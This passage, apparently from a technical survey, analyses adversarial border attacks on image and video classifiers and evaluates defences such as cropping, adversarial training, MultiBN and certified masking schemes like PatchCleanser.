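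On the convolutional networks, each step changes a pixel value by 10 levels out of 255 at first, and the steps shrink to a minimum of 3 levels as the strip widens. After the label changes, the program keeps widening the strip until the pixel changes are faint enough or the steps reach their minimum.

Alrasheedi and Zhong attacked two VGGs, two ResNets and two EfficientNets trained to recognise ten ImageNet classes, as well as a vision transformer in two versions, one with those ten classes and one with 200 others. Each attack was untargeted and had full access to the model. These are the average success rates on pictures the models had classified correctly:

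| Width of the strip | Share of the picture | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 8% | 55.8% |
| 10 pixels | 17% | 81.6% |
| 20 pixels | 32% | 95.2% |
| 30 pixels | 46% | 97.5% |
| 40 pixels | 58% | 98.7% |

The 95.2% in the paper's abstract therefore requires changing a third of the picture. As the linear calculation predicts, a faint border needs far more pixels than a visible one.

It is unclear whether people would notice the change. The paper measures visibility only by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average squared change with the brightness range. Its average of 41.37 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about two levels over the whole picture, but the changes are all in the strip, so they are stronger there. With 15 steps of at least 3 levels, a value can move by 45 levels or more. The paper's comparison with visible borders also contains an error.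 It lists one border with a ratio of 40 decibels and a mean squared error of 1,040, which would correspond to about 18 decibels.

For comparison, the researchers covered the edge of each picture with a visible border, five pixels wide, computed for that picture. These borders succeeded on 85% to 99.7% of pictures with the convolutional networks and on at least 99% with the transformers. This is direct evidence that borders can fool a vision transformer, but not that a single border would work on every picture. A 50 × 50 patch in the corner did no better on any of the models, but it had only 2,500 pixels, compared with the border's 4,380.

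Alrasheedi and Zhong also used Grad-CAM on three pictures. In two of them, the faint attack made the heatmap highlight areas away from the edge. They suggest that the attack redirects the model indirectly by changing the contrast between parts of the picture. This is a conjecture based on very few examples, and they leave testing it to future work.

### Borders that give a model another task

Some borders make a model perform a useful task instead of causing errors. In one of the reprogramming experiments by Elsayed and colleagues, a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels was placed in the middle of a 299 × 299 input. With an optimised border around the digit, an Inception V3 model trained on ImageNet classified 97.5% of new digits correctly.

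In a linear model, the border adds the same amount to a label's score whatever the digit is, so it can't change how the model responds to the digit. In a real network, the border can switch some units on and others off, which changes what the later layers do with the picture. The experiment shows that such interactions are possible when the border fills 99% of the input, but it doesn't show how much the effect of a three-pixel border depends on them.

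What a network has learned also matters. With random weights, five of the six networks classified only 10% to 45% of the digits correctly, though the sixth reached 93%. Elsayed and colleagues note that such networks may simply be harder to optimise against.

In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng and colleagues tested a learned border on CLIP, which classifies pictures by matching them with written descriptions. They added the learned values to the pixels around each picture's edge, which made up about 46% of its area. Average accuracy across 12 image datasets rose from 54.2% to 78.2%, and accuracy on satellite pictures of land use rose from 40.0% to 96.4%.

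They also compared the border with square patches on the satellite pictures. The border worked best overall, and patches in a fixed position did better than patches in random positions. They attribute the border's advantage to objects usually being in the centre, which is an odd explanation for these pictures because forest or farmland often fills the whole view. The benefit of a fixed position is more relevant to attacks, because an adversarial border is also in a fixed position.

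### Which explanations hold up

Any explanation also has to fit the failure of targeted borders to transfer between VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

Zero padding alone doesn't explain this, because both networks use it and the weakness should have carried over. Resemblance to the target class doesn't explain it either. Both networks can recognise a real digital clock, so a border that looked like one should have worked at least occasionally on both.

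The linear model predicts the failure if the two networks give the border pixels unrelated weights. This is an assumption, because nobody has compared how the two networks respond to the same border pixels, but it is consistent with the results for patches. Gu and colleagues found that patches computed for one picture and one model hardly worked on other models, even when aligned with the squares.

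Averaging and attention let a local pattern decide a network's answer, but they don't determine which pattern works. Two networks can therefore share this weakness but require different borders to exploit it.

The evidence for these explanations is uneven. Researchers found that changing the attention mechanism weakened the attack, but they tested patches rather than borders. The role of averaging follows from the design of ResNet-50, but nobody seems to have measured how much it contributes to a border's success. The evidence on padding comes from attacks that make faint changes to very small images.

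A fairly simple experiment could settle whether the edge matters. It would compare trained rings with the same number of pixels at different distances from the edge, on networks with and without averaging. No one appears to have published this comparison for the older classifiers or for any model released in 2025 or 2026.

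## Defences and what they cost

A defender knows in advance where a border will be, but not where a movable patch will be. The attack by Croce and colleagues likewise treats a border's position as fixed, whereas it searches for the best positions when it changes scattered pixels. Because the position is known, a defender can simply hide the edge of the image from the classifier. Other options are to train the classifier on attacked examples or to adapt defences built against patches.

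### Hiding the edge from the classifier

Suppose the software removes c pixels from every side of a picture x before the classifier f receives it:

```
answer for x = f(crop(x, c))
```

If the defender crops c pixels from every side of a picture before classifying it, a border no wider than c can't change the answer, because the classifier receives only the central region. This holds even if the attacker has the model's weights and unlimited queries. The guarantee applies to any classifier and needs no retraining, but it covers only the effect of the border, so the classifier can still get the cropped picture wrong.

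The defender has to choose c without knowing how wide the border will be, and an attacker can respond with a wider one. This costs little with a surrounding border, because the original picture stays complete however thick the border is. Suppose a filter cuts 5% off every side of a video that was 1,080 pixels high before someone added a border of width W. The part of the border that survives at the top is

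```
W - 0.05 * (1080 + 2W) = 0.9W - 54
```

The filter removes any border up to 60 pixels wide. The four-pixel border of the ImageNet experiment corresponds to about 19 pixels at this size. An attacker needs a border about 81 pixels wide to have that much left after filtering. Viewers would notice it, but they would still see the whole video.

A border that covers the edge of the picture must be wider to reach past the crop, so it hides more of it. The attacker could instead leave the outer strip alone and draw a thin ring just inside it. The ring hides no more than the original border did, although a line running through the picture looks stranger than one around it.

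Cropping also discards genuine content. Removing 4 pixels from each side of a 224 × 224 picture takes away 7% of its area, and removing 16 takes away 27%. This creates a new weakness in a moderation filter, because someone could place forbidden text or a small forbidden picture in the discarded strip.

The loss of accuracy is probably smaller than the loss of area, since most photographs have their subject near the middle. Standard test results already include some of this accuracy loss. For example, *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports 84.8% accuracy for the undefended vision transformer on ImageNet pictures that were resized and cropped beforehand.

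A defender could avoid cropping every picture by checking for a border first, but the border-removal programs used in copy detection may miss an optimised one. The defender could also classify each picture twice, with and without its edge, and send it to a human reviewer if the answers differ. This is a simple version of Minority Reports, an earlier defence that covers each part of a picture in turn and raises an alarm when the answers disagree. Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can trigger the alarm every time. This matters more for a self-driving car with nobody to take over than for an upload filter, where an uploader who wants to avoid attention gains nothing from an alarm. Classifying pictures twice would also send the reviewer some innocent ones that have important content at the edge.

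None of this helps against perturbed closing cards, which fill whole video frames. Ignoring the last frames would remove cards at the end of a clip, but Chen and colleagues found that such cards also work elsewhere in it.

### Training on attacked videos

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. For borders, the program looks for the weights θ that minimise

```
average over (x, y) of [ max over b of loss(f_θ(x with border b), y) ]
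```

The inner part finds the worst border b for the current weights, and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand it. The program has to compute new borders after each adjustment, because the old ones may no longer work. If the attack takes five steps, each training step needs about six gradient computations instead of one.

Lo and Patel trained several versions of a 3D ResNeXt-101 on UCF101, each on a single kind of attack, and tested them all on four kinds. As in their transfer test, the borders were ten pixels wide and covered about a third of each 112 × 112 video frame. The other attacks were a 30 × 30 rectangle at a random place in each video frame, faint noise of at most 4 brightness levels, and 100 scattered pixels per video frame. All the attacks were white-box, untargeted and computed separately for each video. The table gives the accuracy of each version:

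| Trained on | No attack | Borders | Rectangles | Faint noise | Scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean videos only | 89.0% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 3.3% | 8.4% |
| Borders | 84.6% | 80.5% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Rectangles | 82.6% | 54.0% | 69.0% | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| Faint noise | 78.6% | 0.6% | 5.0% | 49.0% | 67.1% |
| Scattered pixels | 83.5% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 36.9% | 69.5% |

Training a network on borders protects it well against them but lowers its accuracy on clean videos by 4.4 percentage points. It gives almost no protection against rectangles. The network may have learned to ignore its outer ten pixels, which would leave the middle as exposed as before. A network trained on rectangles can't rely on position, because they appear anywhere, which may be why its protection carries over to borders much better than the reverse. Training on faint noise or scattered pixels doesn't help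 against borders at all.

The 80.5% also gives a rough idea of how much cropping would reduce accuracy, because these borders hide so much of the picture. A plain grey border should do no more harm than an optimised one of the same width. If the defender painted the outer ten pixels of every video frame grey, the network trained on borders should therefore still get about 80% right. That is 8.5 points below the undefended network on whole videos, with a third of the picture hidden. The estimate is loose, because an attack of only five steps may leave traces of the original content in the border. It may not apply to tasks where the edges matter more than they do for recognising actions.

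Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, trained one network on four kinds of attack, including borders. They regularly measured how much loss each kind still caused and used the more harmful kinds more often. On 100 UCF101 videos, borders reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 93.0% to 0%. The adversarially trained network got 92.6% right without an attack and 80.2% with borders. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about eight points, but the result is close to Lo and Patel's.

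Adding a second network, which tries to clean each video before classification, raised accuracy under border attack to 86.6%, but the same combination was only 79.3% accurate without an attack. An attack that improves accuracy can't be working as intended, and Kinfu and Vidal note that they didn't attack the cleaning network. The 86.6% is therefore no evidence of protection against someone who knows about the cleaning network and attacks both networks together.

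The same test included video compression as a defence, which raised accuracy under border attack from 0% to 10.0%, compared with about 50% for attacks that change selected video frames.

### MultiBN: protection against unseen attacks

A defender can't train on every possible attack, so Lo and Patel designed MultiBN to handle attacks it hadn't seen in training. They trained it on rectangles and faint noise, and held back borders and scattered pixels for testing.

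BN stands for batch normalisation, a step that many networks repeat after each layer. It rescales every feature value z:

```
z' = γ * (z - mean) / (standard deviation) + β
```

In batch normalisation, the mean and standard deviation come from the training data, and the network learns γ and β. The features of attacked videos have a different mean and spread from those of clean videos, so one set of these four values can't fit both. MultiBN has three sets, which Lo and Patel call branches: one for clean videos, one for attacks like faint noise and one for visible attacks like rectangles. The branches share all the other weights, so the network grows very little.

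A selector, which is a smaller video network, estimates which group a video belongs to. It produces three shares that add up to one, and MultiBN mixes the outputs of the branches accordingly:

```
z' = ρ_1 * z'_clean + ρ_2 * z'_faint + ρ_3 * z'_visible
```

The selector has never been given a border, but it should send one to the visible branch because a border resembles a rectangle more than it resembles faint noise.

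Lo and Patel tested MultiBN on two networks with UCF101, on one with HMDB-51, and on an image classifier with CIFAR-10. The borders on CIFAR-10's small images were three pixels wide and again covered a third of the picture. The last row gives the best result among four other training methods, which also didn't use borders in training.

| | UCF101, ResNeXt-101 | UCF101, Wide ResNet-50 | HMDB-51, ResNeXt-101 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
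|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no attack | 89.0% | 88.4% | 65.1% | 94.3% |
| MultiBN, no attack | 74.2% | 77.4% | 51.1% | 94.2% |
| Undefended, borders | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MultiBN, borders | 44.3% | 48.1% | 7.8% | 66.7% |
| Best other method, borders | 18.5% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 60.5% |

MultiBN clearly beats the alternatives on UCF101, but it lowers accuracy on clean videos by 11 to 15 points and still misclassifies more than half of the bordered ones. On HMDB-51 it offers very little protection, since random guessing among 51 classes would already be right 2% of the time. Its accuracy there is also low against the attacks it was trained on, at 22.0% for faint noise and 23.7% for rectangles, so the problem isn't specific to borders.

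Much of the lost accuracy seems to come from the selector. When Lo and Patel trained a version without it and picked the right branch by hand, accuracy on the ResNeXt was 83.7% for clean videos and 57.0% for bordered ones. Using the visible branch for every video gave 83.0% and 57.0%. This is better than the full MultiBN on both clean and bordered videos, but worse on faint noise, where accuracy is 23.5% instead of 44.6%. A defender who worries mainly about borders would do better with that branch, and better still by training on borders directly.

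### Whether the attacks were strong enough

A defended model's accuracy under one attack is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the strongest attack. Kinfu and Vidal criticise the MultiBN tests for using weak attacks, and those attacks did run for only five steps, compared with the 1,000 that Croce and colleagues used for their white-box borders.

They also show that the attack's strength depends heavily on step size. With faint noise limited to 8 brightness levels, the attack was strongest with steps of about 1.8 levels and clearly weaker with smaller or larger ones. The best step size grew in proportion to the limit, but they measured this only for limits up to 12 levels. A border can use all 255 levels, so their formula is no guide to the right step size for a border attack.

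Lo and Patel did try an attack designed for MultiBN, which aims at the selector as well as the classifier. It maximises

```
loss of the classifier + λ * loss of the selector
```

Accuracy rose as λ moved away from zero, so targeting the selector weakened the attack. They conclude that this attack fails to break MultiBN. The test is too limited to support much confidence in the defence, because the attack had to pursue two goals in the same five steps.

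The attack also optimises for any mistake by the selector, whereas an attacker should aim for one particular mistake. When Lo and Patel computed borders through a single branch and used the same branch for classification, accuracy was 5.9% for the clean branch and 1.9% for the faint-noise branch. A stronger attack would pick one of these branches, push the selector towards it and optimise the border for it, with hundreds of steps and several random starts. The selector's formula also contains random numbers. If it draws new ones each time it runs, the attacker should average the gradient over many draws, as in expectation over transformation.

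Lo and Patel checked in four ways for a common fault, in which a defence only makes the gradient useless to the attacker. Attacks with several steps were more effective than those with one, white-box attacks were more effective than transferred ones, larger changes reduced accuracy more, and unlimited changes reduced it to zero. These results make the fault less likely. However, a model can pass all four checks and still fail against a longer or better-tuned attack, so the true accuracy of Lo and Patel's model under border attack could be well below 44.3%.

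### Guarantees from voting

Certified defences prove that no attack within a given region, however strong, can change the answer. Their main measure is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly and for which the proof works. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends these defences to pictures with several labels, divides them into those that limit how much of the picture each prediction can use and those that cover parts of the picture with masks.

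Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, let a classifier see only one narrow column of the picture at a time. It votes once for every possible column, and the class with the most votes wins. A patch m pixels wide can affect only the columns that overlap it, which is m + s − 1 columns if each is s pixels wide. Each affected vote could move from the leading class to its rival and shrink the lead by two. The answer is therefore safe if, apart from a rule for ties,

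```
lead >= 2 * (m + s - 1)
```

With columns 25 pixels wide, for example, a 42-pixel patch affects 66 of the 224 votes on an ImageNet picture, so the top class has to lead by at least 132 votes. Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of ImageNet pictures against patches of that size, and accuracy without an attack was only 44.6%.

A border defeats this scheme completely. Every column runs from the top edge to the bottom and so contains border pixels, which lets the attacker influence all 224 votes.

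Levine and Feizi also tested square blocks, which do better in principle. A block has 50,176 possible positions on a 224 × 224 picture, because blocks that cross one edge continue at the opposite one. If the blocks are 25 pixels wide and a four-pixel border covers the edge of the picture, a block avoids the border in 192 × 192 = 36,864 positions. The border affects the other 13,312 votes, so the winning class needs a lead of 26,624, more than half of all the votes, compared with 8,712 against a 42 × 42 patch.

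Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, collect all the votes in a single run of a network in which each output cell depends on only a small part of the picture. To certify a prediction, they require the correct class to lead among the unaffected cells by more than the number of affected cells. They state this condition for any list of regions an attacker might control, so it also applies to a ring.

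On CIFAR-10, their method certified 60% of pictures against 5 × 5 patches. If each cell sees 9 × 9 pixels of a 32 × 32 picture, a patch of that size affects at most 169 cells. A border one pixel wide affects 540 and leaves 484 unaffected, so the condition can't hold even if all 484 vote for the right class.

The defender knows where the border is, so they can remove this difficulty by discarding the affected votes, which is a form of cropping. The remaining votes depend only on the inside of the picture, so the attacker controls none of them.

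### Masks made for a square

PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues, works with any classifier. It covers the image with one mask at a time, from a set chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch, and compares the predicted labels. If they all agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask that produced a minority label, keeps it in place and adds every mask in the set in turn as a second one. If all the two-mask predictions match the minority label, it returns that label. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

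The guarantee applies to pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every possible pair of masks when there is no attack. The proof has three steps:

- At least one first mask hides the patch and gives the correct label, so the first round can't agree unanimously on a wrong one.
- If a first mask misses the patch, some second mask hides it and gives the correct label. A wrong minority answer therefore can't pass the second round.
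- If a first mask hides the patch, every second mask also gives the correct label. A correct minority answer therefore always passes.

PatchCleanser needs masks of 64 × 64 pixels to stop a 32 × 32 patch when it uses 36 masks on a 224 × 224 picture. With a vision transformer, it certified 62.1% of ImageNet pictures against a patch of this size, which covers 2% of the picture. Accuracy without an attack was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below the undefended model. The main drawback is speed, at about 0.67 seconds per picture.

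The first step of the proof fails for a border, because no rectangle smaller than the whole picture can hide something that touches all four sides. A covering border four pixels wide has 3,520 pixels, and a 64 × 64 mask in a corner hides only 496 of them, so every masked copy still contains most of the border. If the classifier labels all 36 copies "maypole", PatchCleanser treats the picture as clean because they agree, and returns "maypole".

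Xiang and colleagues describe two extensions. The first uses six mask shapes to defend against any single rectangle that covers up to 1% of the picture, including a thin strip along one side. On 500 ImageNet pictures, its certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a square of the same area. The second applies several masks together to defend against several patches. It certified 45.8% of pictures against two squares of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for one square of 2%.

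A border consists of four strips, so a defender could in theory combine the two extensions. Certifying a picture against four patches means checking it under eight masks at once, so few pictures would probably be certified. It would also waste effort searching for strips whose position is already known.

A single ring-shaped mask c pixels wide is enough, because it hides every border up to that width. With only one mask, there is nothing to compare and no second round, so each picture takes one run of the classifier instead of up to about 1,300. Certified accuracy becomes the accuracy on pictures with their outer c pixels covered.

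A defender who expects either a square patch or a border could add the ring to the 36 square masks, which raises the number of mask pairs to check from 666 to 703. A four-pixel ring and one square together hide at most 15% of the picture, slightly less than two separate squares, so certified accuracy might not fall much. The combined set wouldn't protect against a patch and a border in the same picture. Xiang and colleagues tested squares and other rectangles but no rings.

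### Masking defences in 2025 and 2026

Newer masking defences still assume a compact patch. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks, placed so that exactly k of them hide any patch of a known rectangular size. It reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, 13.4 points more than PatchCleanser. It leaves videos and patches of unknown size to future work.

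CertMask's rule for combining the answers seems to have a gap. If the masked copies disagree, it returns a class that appears exactly k times, or the majority class if there is none. An attacker could design the patch so that one additional copy gives the correct label. The correct class would then appear k + 1 times, and the majority rule could return the wrong label. The gain in speed is also uncertain. By Lyu and colleagues' formula, the settings for the 2% patch require 1,176 masked copies of every picture, while PatchCleanser needs 36 when all the copies agree and about 1,300 at worst.

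PatchCleanser's certificate applies only to clean pictures, but a deployed system must classify pictures that may already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that earlier masking defences can't certify a picture whose label a patch has already changed. MRCert certifies some of these pictures by using up to four masks at once. With 16 × 16 patches on ImageNet, it returned a certified correct label for 35.1% of the pictures misclassified because of the patch, while PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them. The trade-off is that MRCert certifies fewer clean pictures, 39.5% compared with PatchCURE's 53.4% for 32 × 32 patches.

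MRCert's main version assumes one square patch, and certifying against more than one is still hard. Neither PatchCURE nor the best voting defence in the study could certify any picture against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels. Against border attacks, cropping removes the need to know whether a picture is clean, because the cropped picture is the same before and after the attack.

*Filtered-ViT* (2025) criticises the guarantees of voting defences for relying on assumptions about the damage's size and placement that often fail, for example when the damage is irregular or spread over several areas. These assumptions also fail for a border. Apparently no one has published a test of a certified defence against a border on a model released in 2025 or 2026. CertMask's tests used older designs such as ResNet and the original vision transformer.

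A result on traffic signs suggests how to lose less accuracy when covering the edge. Saxena and Verma (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of pictures with normally trained classifiers, because one mask can hide the small symbol in the middle of a sign. Training a ResNet-50 on pictures covered by pairs of the same masks, especially over the centre, raised its certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%. A ring-shaped mask would leave the symbol visible if the sign is in the middle of the picture, and training the classifier on pictures with a covered edge should reduce the remaining loss of accuracy.
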